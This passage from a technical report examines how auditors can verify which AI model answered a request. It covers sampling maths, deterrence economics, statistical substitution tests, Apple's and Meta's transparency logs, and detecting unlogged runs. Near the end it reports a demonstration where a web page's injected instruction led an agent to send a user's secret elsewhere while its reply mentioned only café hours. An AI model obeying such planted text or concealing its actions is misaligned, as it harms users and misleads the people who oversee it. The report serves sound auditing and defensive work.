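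Rounding causes small differences when a provider runs the model honestly. In the tests, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers produced many more large differences, and swapping in a smaller model produced even more. The audit flagged 1.3 to 10.3% of requests served with 8-bit numbers, depending on the model and the type of question, and 42 to 99% of those served by a smaller model. The experiments were too small to measure the false-positive rate directly, but a statistical model fitted to the most extreme honest results puts it below 1 in 100,000.

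Keeping the scores slowed the service by 0.3 to 1.0%. The paper estimates that even the largest open models need only about 1 kilobyte per token, and treats this as negligible because the provider can soon delete the data. But it would be a lot for a registry. At 500 tokens per answer, the fleet of 200,000 chips would produce 8.5 petabytes a day, a thousand times as much as the plain entries. Keeping it all for the six months before the mortgage customer complains would take about 1,500 petabytes. The method therefore suits surprise inspections better than disputes about old answers.

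The design would work with a zero-knowledge proof, but the prototype's "proof" is a check run inside an Intel TEE, and this check takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. Because it relies on a TEE, the method is for now exposed to the physical attacks discussed in the previous section.

### How many entries to check

An auditor doesn't need to rerun everything. Suppose a share p of the entries is false and the auditor picks one at random. It is honest with probability 1 − p. If the auditor picks k entries independently, all of them are honest with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false entry is

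1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

| Number of checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of entries are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,200 | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| 10,800 | Nearly 100% | 99.998% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the registry, so the 3,200 checks work as well for 17 billion entries a day as for a million. Similarly, an opinion poll needs no more people in a large country than in a small one.

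The formula also gives an upper limit on the share of false entries when every check passes. Suppose the auditor has 100 graphics chips, each making zero-knowledge proofs at the speed of zkLLM, which took 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Each chip completes about 108 proofs a day, so the auditor can check about 10,800 entries. Setting (1 − p)^10,800 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.028%. If all the proofs succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's entries were false. The 100 chips are 0.05% of the fleet and check about one entry in 1.6 million.

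Rerunning the model is much faster than generating a proof. Ong and colleagues report that validating a run of a model that size takes 81 milliseconds. If a typical check took that long, one chip could do the day's 10,800 checks in about 15 minutes.

A limit of 0.028% still leaves room for 4.7 million false entries a day. This would probably be good enough for someone who wants to know whether a service generally uses the model it advertises. It wouldn't tell the mortgage customer much about one particular answer. The limit also depends on several assumptions:

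- The auditor picks at random, and the operator can't predict the choice or change an entry afterwards.
- A check always detects a false entry. If it detects only a share d of them, p in the formula becomes p × d.
- Honest entries always pass, or the auditor has some way to find out why one failed.
- Every run has an entry, because the auditor can't pick one that isn't there.

Imperfect detection can greatly increase the number of checks an auditor needs. *IMMACULATE* gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and an audit that detects 1% of the cheating. Then p × d = 0.1%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the provider, compared with 29 if detection were perfect.

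Auditors may also need to tolerate a few failed audits. *IMMACULATE* suggests running 3,000 audits a day and accepting up to three failures, to protect honest providers. The same provider would then be caught on about a third of days, and almost certainly within a month.

Token-DiFR fits the formula less well because each check covers a pool of answers. If only one answer in a thousand is false, the honest answers in the pool will usually mask it.

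### Making cheating unprofitable

Where money is at stake, the auditor doesn't need to catch every cheat. It's enough that cheating loses money on average. Lin and Zhang work this out for the Open Inference Market, where owners of graphics cards answer prompts for pay. The market holds back each worker's earnings for a set period, and a worker who is caught cheating loses everything still held. Cheating doesn't pay if

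audit rate × detection rate × forfeitable earnings ≥ gain from cheating.

They assume that a worker does 2,000 jobs a day, that the market holds earnings for seven days and that an audit detects 90% of cheating. A worker who has been active for a week then has the pay for 14,000 jobs at risk. The gain from cheating on a job is at most the pay for that job, since an honest worker's costs have to be lower than the pay. In units of one job's pay, the condition is

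audit rate × 0.9 × 14,000 ≥ 1,

so the market needs to audit at least one job in 12,600. For 2,000 jobs a day, this is 0.16 audits per worker. Lin and Zhang double it for safety, which gives 0.32 audits a day, or about one every three days.

A worker who does ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the audit rate can be a tenth as high and the number of audits per day stays the same. New workers have no earnings to lose, so they need more audits at first. A new worker who does 2,000 jobs a day needs about 21 audits during the first week.

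False flags set a limit in the other direction. If an audit wrongly flags an honest worker, that worker loses the pay for 14,000 jobs. Lin and Zhang assume that honest workers will put up with losing 1% of their income this way. With a false-flag rate of 1%, this means

audit rate × 0.01 × 14,000 ≤ 0.01,

so the market can audit at most one job in 14,000. But it has to audit at least one in 12,600 to deter cheating. No audit rate satisfies both.

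Holding earnings for longer doesn't help, because it increases the honest worker's loss as much as the cheat's. With any holding period, the false-flag rate has to be at most 0.9%, or 0.45% for the double safety margin. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the market could audit between one job in 12,600 and one in 1,400.

It isn't clear that current tests are accurate enough. Even the 1% false-alarm limit that Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results is too high. Their test separated honest and altered runs so well in large batches that a stricter limit might work, but someone would have to measure this for each model and type of chip. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to BeeNet with random choice turned off, and the answers within each model were identical word for word. They acknowledge that 16 requests are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Appeals can lower the effective rate,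 and so can letting the auditor leave unclear cases undecided.

The calculation also assumes that a cheat gains only what it saves on computing, but a bank may gain far more than that from a false answer. If the gain were 1,000 times the pay for the job, the market would have to audit one job in 13, and the tolerable false-flag rate would fall to 0.0009%. A bank that runs its own model also has no earnings for a market to hold back, so a regulator would need to threaten it with a fine.

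### Choosing the sample after the log is fixed

As with the random paths in the previous section, nobody should be able to predict which entries an auditor will check until the witnesses have countersigned the log. In the Open Inference Market, each job's terms name a public random number that is released only after the deadline for logging the receipt. Anyone can then hash the receipt together with that number and read the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below the audit rate, an auditor checks the job.

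Outsiders can repeat the calculation for every receipt in the log, so the gateway that assigns the jobs can't exempt favored parties from audits. A job with no receipt goes into a dispute process, so no one can avoid an audit by losing the receipt.

This depends on the log being append-only. If a worker could change the receipt after seeing the number, one small change would almost always produce a fraction above the audit rate. Rinberg and colleagues keep their selection secret instead. Secrecy works for a company looking for thieves on its own servers, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had chosen the sample fairly.

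### Who can run the checks

Anyone with a suitable chip can check entries this way if the model's weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts without random sampling, so they didn't need the seeds. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model it advertises, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of its advertised 8-bit version. The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

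These three were not necessarily cheating. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. If the entry had specified the template and system prompt, the auditor could have reproduced the same conversation. Tests that turn off random sampling are also easy to evade, since a dishonest company could use the right model only for those requests.

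Outsiders can't run a model whose weights are secret. The company can check its own traffic to find bugs and intruders, but customers have to trust what it reports. For independent evidence, the company would have to give the weights to an auditor it trusts, or let the auditor work in a secure facility that lets only the results out. Rival governments would need to agree on who controls the computers in that facility, because a compromised machine could leak the weights or report false matches.

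The auditor also needs the readable prompt, since the model can't be rerun from a hash. If a complaint arrives after six months, the auditor can rerun the model only if the bank has kept everything a late proof would require, plus the original serving software.

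## Can users tell from the answers alone which model served them?

Users who have only the answers can test them statistically for evidence of which model produced them. These tests are the only check on a registry's entries that doesn't need the operator's help, because an auditor can buy answers like any other customer. Rerunning a logged inference requires the model, the prompt and the settings, which the auditor usually needs the operator's help to get. Statistical tests of answers have also produced most of the evidence on how often services swap models.

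The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the claimed model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. The auditor can run the trusted copy if the weights are public. Otherwise, the maker's own service has to be the reference, so the auditor can check a reseller but not the maker. In the mortgage example, outsiders have no trusted copy of the bank's private model, so they could only compare this month's answers with last month's.

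### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a test for models with public weights:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service once and runs the same prompt 100 times on the trusted copy.
2. The auditor scores all 101 answers. For each token, the trusted copy lists the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor notes the position of the one in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of these positions. If three tokens were the model's first, first and eighth choices, the score is (0 + 0 + 2.08) / 3 = 0.69.
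3. The auditor works out where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If 70 of them have lower scores, its rank is 0.70. A random number settles ties.
4. The auditor repeats this for 100 different prompts.

If the service runs the claimed model in the same way as the auditor, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere. The 100 ranks should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to make them bunch up. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching. With n ranks sorted from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, it is

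ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

Four evenly spaced ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a test statistic of about 0.02. The ranks 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.51, which is above the usual cut-off of about 0.46. An honest service exceeds that cut-off 5% of the time.

The service receives each prompt only once, and the prompts come from real conversations, so it can't easily recognise the audit and behave well only while it lasts. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on services that replaced anything from none to all of their answers. Averaged over that range, the test detected 4-bit versions of three small models 39 to 64% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions 5 to 13% of the time, hardly better than the false-alarm rate.

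### Honest changes and small frauds

The rank test checks whether a service behaves exactly like the auditor's copy of the model, and an honest service often doesn't. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system prompt, to a single space, the stock line "You are a helpful assistant" or a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. The rank test wrongly reported a different model in 8 of the 15 cases. Model Equality Testing, an older method that compares answers character by character, did so in 10, including three of the five cases where the prompt was a single space.

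Collecting more answers makes false accusations more likely, because a test sensitive enough to find any difference will eventually find harmless ones too. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, whose providers may legitimately switch the model's reasoning on or off. When it compared honest services with a single standard set-up, false accusations rose from 24% to 37% on average as the audit quadrupled in size. With reasoning switched off, the rank test and Model Equality Testing rejected every honest audit.

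A wider tolerance doesn't solve the problem. In the same experiments, some permitted changes to settings shifted an agent's behaviour several times more than compressing the model to 4 bits did. When Lu and colleagues set the tolerance just wide enough to pass every honest service, they caught only 26% of substitutes.

Small shares of substituted answers are hard to see for a different reason. Suppose a substituted answer shifts the score by δ on average, individual scores vary by σ, and the service substitutes a share ρ of its answers. The average over N answers then shifts by ρδ, while chance moves it by about σ/√N. For the shift to be k times as large as the chance variation, the auditor needs

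N = (kσ / ρδ)².

Detecting a service that replaces 5% of its answers therefore takes 100 times as many requests as detecting one that replaces half. Loosening the test to accept honest configurations makes small frauds even harder to detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the rank test and Model Equality Testing in *API-TAIL* to accept 16 to 18 honest configurations. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers.

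### How newer tests separate the two

API-TAIL relies on the idea that a change of settings shifts every answer a little, while a substitute model produces a few very odd ones. For each answer, the auditor computes how improbable the tokens are under the claimed model, subtracts the value expected if that model had written the answer, and divides by the standard deviation. The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the shift shared by all the answers. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags a service if more than 7 in 200 score that high.

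Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses. Their sample included 26 endpoints (a single model offered by a single provider) that appeared honest from their documentation and a short test. Simulated audits falsely flagged each of these endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. To measure detection, the researchers mixed answers from substitute models into genuine ones. The table shows how often the test caught each of three substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B when given 200 short answers.

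| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another maker | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% |

Longer answers usually helped, but when the previous release came from its developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even with 400 requests. The test handles changes of temperature well but can mistake a system prompt for a substitute model. It flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

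*AgentProv* identifies a model by its choice of tools rather than its wording. The auditor gives an AI agent a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. Models develop stable preferences among such tools during training, and a system prompt rarely changes them. With 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. In an experiment with altered system prompts, it raised one false alarm in 15 cases.

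The trade-off is low sensitivity to partial substitution. A service could answer half of its requests with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o and still pass. Lu and colleagues also got much worse results when they rebuilt the test from its description and applied it to coding agents. It wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default set-up. The low false-alarm rate that Wang and colleagues report probably doesn't hold for services that change more than the system prompt.

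*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler questions. The test asks the service to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each one with how often a trusted service did in stored answers. Asking five questions 50 times each detected nearly all of the 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models priced.

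Their method can also estimate the share of substituted answers. If the claimed model picks the number 7 in 60% of cases and the substitute in 20%, a service that picks it in 50% is probably using the substitute for a quarter of its requests, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. In simulations with 50 answers per question, the typical error was about 6 percentage points when the two models were mixed evenly. But honest changes to a service can also make it fail the test. When DeepSeek's Flash model was asked to answer directly, or in lower case, it failed at least 99% of audits. A dishonest reseller could also learn to recognise the test's unusual questions and send them to the real model.

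Lu and colleagues include honest variations in the claim they test. The auditor lists six to nine permitted configurations, collects sample behaviour for each, and accuses the service only if the evidence rules out every one. The evidence includes how the agent approaches coding tasks and how it answers separate test questions. A single configuration has to explain all of it, so a provider can't use one configuration to excuse how the agent works and another to excuse its choice of words.

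Across 18 experimental settings and 44 models, *CertClaim*'s false accusation rate was statistically consistent with its 5% limit. On average, it rated a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service 99.2% of the time. It did worst on models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model. If the provider recognised half of the separate test questions and answered them with the real model, the detection rate for a 4-bit version fell to 15%.

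Of these methods, *CertClaim* handles honest changes best, if the list of permitted configurations is complete. API-TAIL is better when a service swaps a small share of ordinary chat answers.

### How common is substitution?

The share of endpoints flagged depends heavily on which ones are tested and how. Wang and colleagues cite an audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who developed Model Equality Testing and found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints behaved differently from the reference model. Zhu and colleagues flagged two of the four commercial endpoints they tested. Wang and colleagues then ran three tests on the same nine endpoints, all reached through the reseller OpenRouter. Model Equality Testing rejected eight, the rank test seven and *AgentProv* two. Five of the nine charged for more prompt tokens than the auditor sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt. Many of the rejections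 were therefore probably caused by hidden prompts rather than by a different model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* reports the highest rate of apparent outright substitution, which it found among unofficial resellers. It tested eight models at each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed an identity check. In a trial with known models, the same check wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services, so chance can't explain the result.

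Only six of the 11 looked like a clear downgrade, such as a small open model in place of GPT-4o-mini. Four looked like a larger or newer model than the one advertised, and one looked like a different version of the same model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, but their scores on a mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5's. A model with 9 billion parameters would be unlikely to score that high, so the check may have correctly detected a change but misidentified the model.

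Passing the check didn't guarantee good service either. All three resellers passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google. The paper suggests that the resellers may have turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A registry entry could list the right weights but would not show such a change unless it also recorded the reasoning setting.

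Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, also found silent model substitutions among ten commercial gateways, along with bills that didn't match the published prices. To catch mid-conversation switches, they held 25-turn chats, checked whether the model still remembered details from the start, and tracked the count of cached tokens, which drops when the model changes.

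Better-documented services show less sign of fraud. In Wang and colleagues' test, nine OpenAI models resold through OpenRouter all matched the official versions. None of the 26 endpoints in the API-TAIL study regularly produced the excess of odd answers expected if a very different model handled a large share of requests. Neither result rules out substitution in a small share of requests, or by a model very close to the claimed one.

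So substitution is a real problem among unofficial resellers and probably much rarer elsewhere. None of these audits measured what share of a live service's answers came from the wrong model. In the API-TAIL study and in Miao and colleagues' simulations, the researchers created the mixtures themselves.

### A verdict on a service or on one answer

Even a perfect outside test would be of little use to the mortgage customer. If it showed that a service used the wrong model for 10% of its answers, then without other evidence there would still be a 90% chance that the right model wrote the customer's "Yes". A log entry with a complete proof shows whether the right model wrote that particular answer.

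*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test single responses without a full proof, but it needs the provider's cooperation. An auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains an add-on that makes the model use them more often when it summarises its reasoning for the user. The auditor then counts those words in a summary. The result applies only to the summary, because a provider could generate the summary with the right model and the answer with another.

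Outside tests can still expose a false log. If every entry for a service lists the same model fingerprint, and a reliable test shows that the answers didn't all come from that model, some of the entries must be wrong, though the auditor won't know which.

The log can also make the tests more accurate. If the entries record the precision, temperature and reasoning setting, the auditor can compare the service with that configuration instead of allowing for every configuration an honest service might use. The auditor would still need the text of any secret system prompt. If a service openly sends some requests to a cheaper model and logs that model's fingerprint, the auditor can test each model's answers separately instead of testing a mixture.

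The rank test and API-TAIL need only one answer to each prompt, so for models with public weights they could use answers that customers already have. After the witnesses have signed the log, an auditor could pick entries at random and ask the customers who received those answers for the text and receipts. The operator would have served the answers before anyone chose them for a test, so it could not have given them special treatment. Random selection would also avoid the bias of relying on volunteers, who would mostly send in answers that had seemed strange to them.

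## What do the public logs that AI companies already run record?

Apple and Meta both have public logs for their private AI services, and the entries describe software and hardware. Each company adds an entry when it releases a new version of a program, but not when somebody asks a question. An auditor who wanted to sample the services' answers would therefore have no list to sample from.

The public logs identify the programs that may handle users' requests and deliberately leave out the requests themselves. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the service, requires that only the user can see the data in a request. Apple's staff can't see it, and no trace may remain after the answer is sent, even in debugging logs. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets a similar aim for users' messages. Outside researchers can check these promises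 by examining the logged programs for any that keep or leak data.

A registry of inferences would work against this aim even if it contained only commitments, because it would still show when and how often people used the service. Meta tries to hide much less revealing information from itself, such as how much data passes between some of its own servers.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

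Apple's devices run AI models locally when they can, and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute. Suppose someone asks their phone to summarise a long document. In Apple's design, the request goes through these steps:

1. The phone builds a request from the prompt, the model it wants and the settings. It adds a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
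2. A relay that another company runs hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, offers the phone a small group of servers without knowing who is asking.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation. It compares the measurements with the releases in Apple's public log and rejects any server whose software isn't there.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
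5. A server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request. It also discards its disk's encryption keys at every restart, so anything it saved by mistake becomes unreadable.

An iPhone refuses to use a server running unlogged software, much as a browser refuses an unlogged web certificate. This works better than refusing an unlogged answer, because the check happens before the user has sent or read anything, and the phone can try another server. But Apple makes both the phone and the AI service, so users have to trust that the phone does the check.

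Apple promised to put the measurements of all the service's code in an append-only log. It also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac in a simulated server. The phone accepts a release as soon as it is in the log, so the software could handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it.

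Listed software can also be faulty. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's listed software that earned its finder a $150,000 bounty. Apple has independent auditors report on how it sets up and verifies the servers, but those reports don't evaluate the AI services that run on them.

### Google's hardware in Apple's fleet

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on machines with Nvidia graphics chips and Intel processors. Apple wanted these machines for its most demanding tasks, such as agents that use tools. Apple also still uses its own servers, according to InfoQ (2026).

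Apple keeps a second record, an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, to guard against tampering in the supply chain. An attestation from a chip that isn't in the ledger should look suspicious even if its signature is valid. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to pass this check.

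A hardware ledger could also help a treaty inspector work out the chips' full capacity, but it would cover only the machines in this fleet and would not record the work they did. Apple did not say in the announcement who may read the ledger.

Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and promised an updated security guide later in 2026. *Change record* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, dates one revision of the guide to 7 July. It compares the old and new contents pages. The new page lists chapters on how Apple makes releases transparent and how to communicate with the log, but none that names Google Cloud. Whether Apple has since published the promised update is unconfirmed.

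### What Cloudflare's log holds for WhatsApp

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarise their messages or get help with writing. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised 20 October 2026) describes a design much like Apple's. The main difference is that another company, Cloudflare, keeps the log. WhatsApp connects to a server only if Cloudflare has signed the hash of the server's software.

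The log has five kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it identifies | Can outside researchers inspect the contents? |
|---|---|---|
| Software images | The programs on the protected machines | Yes |
| Revocation lists | Items that Meta has withdrawn | Yes |
| Models | The models that produce the answers | No |
| System prompts | The instructions that Meta writes for its models | No |
| Authorised hosts | The processors that may handle requests | Yes |

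Meta may delay the release of software that contains unannounced security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. It keeps the models and prompts private and puts only their hashes in the log.

Those two kinds of entry make the log most like an inference registry. If the bank used this system and added "recommend our own products first" to its system prompt, it would have to log a new hash before its servers could use the new prompt. Outsiders would see when the prompt changed but not its text. One entry covers every request that uses the prompt.

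The log also stays small. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, or about 2,900 a year, and updates its base software about once a week. By comparison, logging inference on the fleet of 200,000 chips in the earlier calculation would take 17 billion entries a day.

An append-only log keeps old versions forever, including those with known flaws, so Meta gives entries expiry dates. Base software expires after a few weeks and models after some months. Meta can also withdraw an item early by adding it to a revocation list, and each signed copy of that list is valid for 24 hours.

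Cloudflare signs, numbers and dates each entry in the log for WhatsApp's Private Processing, but the log has no Merkle tree. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that nothing tied each entry to the one before. If Meta and Cloudflare colluded, they could show a new reader a different history from the one earlier readers saw. Two readers could detect this only by comparing every entry. A hash chain, like the one Sparysh and Verteletskyi propose for small robots, would let them compare a single hash instead.

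Hess and colleagues recommended a chain at first and a Merkle tree later. Meta replied that an attack already required two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would rely less on trust in any one outside party. The October 2026 white paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party."

### The record on the user's phone

WhatsApp can record individual requests, but only on the user's phone and only if the user turns this on. The user can then export a report with the type and time of each request, the messages sent, the answer, and the attestations of all the protected machines that handled the request. The report also includes Cloudflare's signatures and the numbers of the matching log entries. Apple's guide has an appendix on a similar feature, the Apple Intelligence Report.

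WhatsApp's report is similar to the receipt that a registry would give its users, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute. The hardware signs the key for the connection, a random number from the phone, and the list of loaded software, models and prompts, but not the messages or the answer. A user could change "No" to "Yes" in the report, and an outsider could not detect the change from the attestation.

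Meta could fix this by having the protected machine sign a commitment to the answer as well, as some of the hardware designs discussed earlier do. If only the phone kept the signed copy, Meta would learn nothing more about the user. The mortgage customer could then prove what the assistant said without a public log entry for the conversation.

### Lessons from two audits

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system before its launch. The Trail of Bits team, led by Hess, found 28 issues in February 2025, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* set out the main lessons in April 2026. Meta had fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and had left eight open, all of low severity or informational. Two of the four partly fixed issues were of high severity.

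The other audit, by NCC Group, took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and had not yet fixed the remaining one, which was low-risk.

Several of the findings concern ways in which a server could pass the check against the log and still be unsafe.

Meta's measurements originally covered the software but not some of the data it loaded at startup, including certain settings and a description of the machine's hardware. A malicious insider could have used either to change how the machine behaved, and its measurements would still have matched the log. Meta now restricts the settings and measures the hardware description.

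Attestations did not at first include a fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into a machine once could have kept using its attestation from another computer. Meta later added the number.

WhatsApp accepted log entries of any age, so an insider could have brought back old software with a known flaw. Hess and colleagues rated this as informational, while Bakos Lang and colleagues put it among their three most notable findings. The higher rating seems right, because publishing a flaw in old software gives attackers a reason to bring that software back. Meta set the base software to expire after three weeks.

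Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and WhatsApp did not check which log an entry came from, so it would have accepted malicious software from a test log that nobody monitored. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw high severity, and WhatsApp now accepts entries only from a fixed list of logs. A payment service that requires receipts from an inference registry would need a similar list.

Meta's hashes of private files left out the file names. Someone could rename the files in a set of prompts so that the system used one of them for a different purpose, without changing the hash. Hess and colleagues list this as unresolved in their detailed results, although they count it as fixed in their summary. Meta replied that these files contain no code. That reasonably addresses the risk of a break-in, but an investigator who wants to know which prompt shaped a response needs a hash that also covers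 the names.

Researchers could inspect Meta's finished programs but could not rebuild them from source code and compare the hashes. Hess and colleagues thought a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never find. Meta has since automated its builds and based more of the system on open-source software, but outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images when the review ended. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that full verification would require open source code and reproducible builds for everything in the system.

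Meta logs the processors it uses. It began doing this because WhatsApp originally accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD processor of the right kind, even one outside Meta's data centres. The log helps outsiders spot a processor whose key is known to be stolen, but they still can't tell whether somebody tampered with a processor before Meta added it.

### What a user can infer

If the hardware is sound and the phone does its check, a user can conclude that only listed software could have handled their request. This holds for every request, without a record of any of them, because the phone sends readable data only to machines running listed software.

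For some purposes, this is better than a registry. If the bank built its mortgage assistant this way and listed only one model, every customer would know which model had answered, without an entry or a proof for each conversation. The bank couldn't secretly switch to a cheaper model, because the servers would load only models in the log.

Several versions in a log may be valid at once. Meta releases its base software weekly, and each version expires after three weeks, so about three could be valid on any given day. An investigator with only the log could narrow the software that handled a request down to those versions, but would need the report from the user's phone to find the exact one.

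Software listed in the log may also send data out by design. When WhatsApp's assistant needs recent information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each no longer than 100 characters. It does not link the queries to the user's identity, and users can turn the feature off. The log can help researchers find such transfers, but users still have to decide whether they are acceptable.

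The inference also covers less when a service retains information. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes plans for memory that persists between requests and is available across a user's devices. Apple's July contents page lists an agent that keeps limited information during a conversation. If a service stores data for longer, its users also need to know which later versions of the software will be able to read that data.

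None of the five kinds of entry in Meta's log records how many requests the listed software handled. Meta's protected machines can send simple counts, such as the number of requests, to the company's monitoring system, so Meta could publish a daily total without revealing any messages.

The guarantee also applies only to requests from a device that does the check. Models that Meta runs for its own purposes on other machines don't have to appear in Cloudflare's log.

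## How would anyone notice inference that was never logged?

An append-only log protects only the entries it contains. If the bank answers a mortgage question without logging the inference, the Merkle tree is still correct, the consistency proofs still pass, and the witnesses still countersign. Evidence that every inference was logged has to come from outside the log.

A run can go missing in three ways:

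- A machine that normally logs its runs skips one.
- A data centre that inspectors know about does work that the operator hasn't declared.
- The run takes place in a data centre that nobody has declared.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use a similar division for treaties. They point out that a cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected, so a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part.

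### Missing entries that a receipt can expose

A customer with a receipt signed by the bank can ask for proof that the entry is in the log. If the bank can't supply that proof, the signed receipt is evidence against it. Auditors who pose as customers can do the same. A random sample of receipts can reveal dropped entries, which a sample of the log can't. The formula for false entries also gives the chance of finding a dropped one.

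An operator could hide runs by issuing no receipts for them. This works only if the user doesn't insist on a receipt, which is easiest to ensure when the operator is also the user. If a company uses its own model to write code or produce training data, nobody outside has a receipt to compare with the log. Baker and colleagues list disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research among the large-scale uses that a check of public AI products would miss.

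### Recording the message before it leaves

Software can close part of this gap by refusing to release anything until the log has recorded it. Shiina and colleagues built this rule into CORDE, a system they described in November 2026. It covers AI agents that handle private data but sometimes need to contact outside services, for example to search the web. The agent runs inside a TEE, and the log, which they call a ledger, runs inside another. Sending a message takes four steps:

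1. The software prepares a record of the exact contents, the recipient, the reason and the user whose data it used.
2. The ledger adds the record to its permanent history.
3. The ledger confirms that it has done so.
4. The software sends the recorded contents to the recorded recipient. Without the confirmation, it sends nothing.

In one demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent did so, but its reply gave only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could find the secret in the ledger's record of the outgoing request. In a larger test, all 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a record in the ledger.

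The 0.44% delay that they measured comes to about 0.7 seconds on a task of two and a half minutes.

A dishonest provider could still record messages in one ledger and show the user another. To prevent this, each ledger creates a key pair inside its protected hardware, and the public key serves as the ledger's identity. The AI service accepts one ledger's public key when it starts and can't change it afterwards. Before sending any data, the user's software checks the service's attestation and requests the ledger key it uses. The signatures on any records the user later retrieves must trace back to the same key.

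The user can also check that no records are missing from the list. The ledger numbers each user's records consecutively, starting at 1. When the user requests them, the ledger signs the latest number together with a fresh random number from the user, so the provider can't reuse an old reply. If the latest number is 40, the user should receive every record from 1 to 40.

CORDE logs disclosures of user data, not inferences. An encrypted answer to the person who asked the question doesn't count as a disclosure, so the whole mortgage conversation might leave no record. An inference registry could adapt CORDE's rule by recording every answer before releasing it. It would also have to record the start of each run, because a run that sends nothing out would otherwise leave no trace.

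Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider won't cheat in ways that users can see. If too many of the ledger's machines crash at once, its keys and latest state are permanently lost, and users get an error instead of their records. Users may be unable to tell whether the crash was an accident or sabotage. A registry meant to withstand a hostile operator would need a stricter rule, perhaps one that treats the loss of a ledger as a violation unless the operator can explain it.

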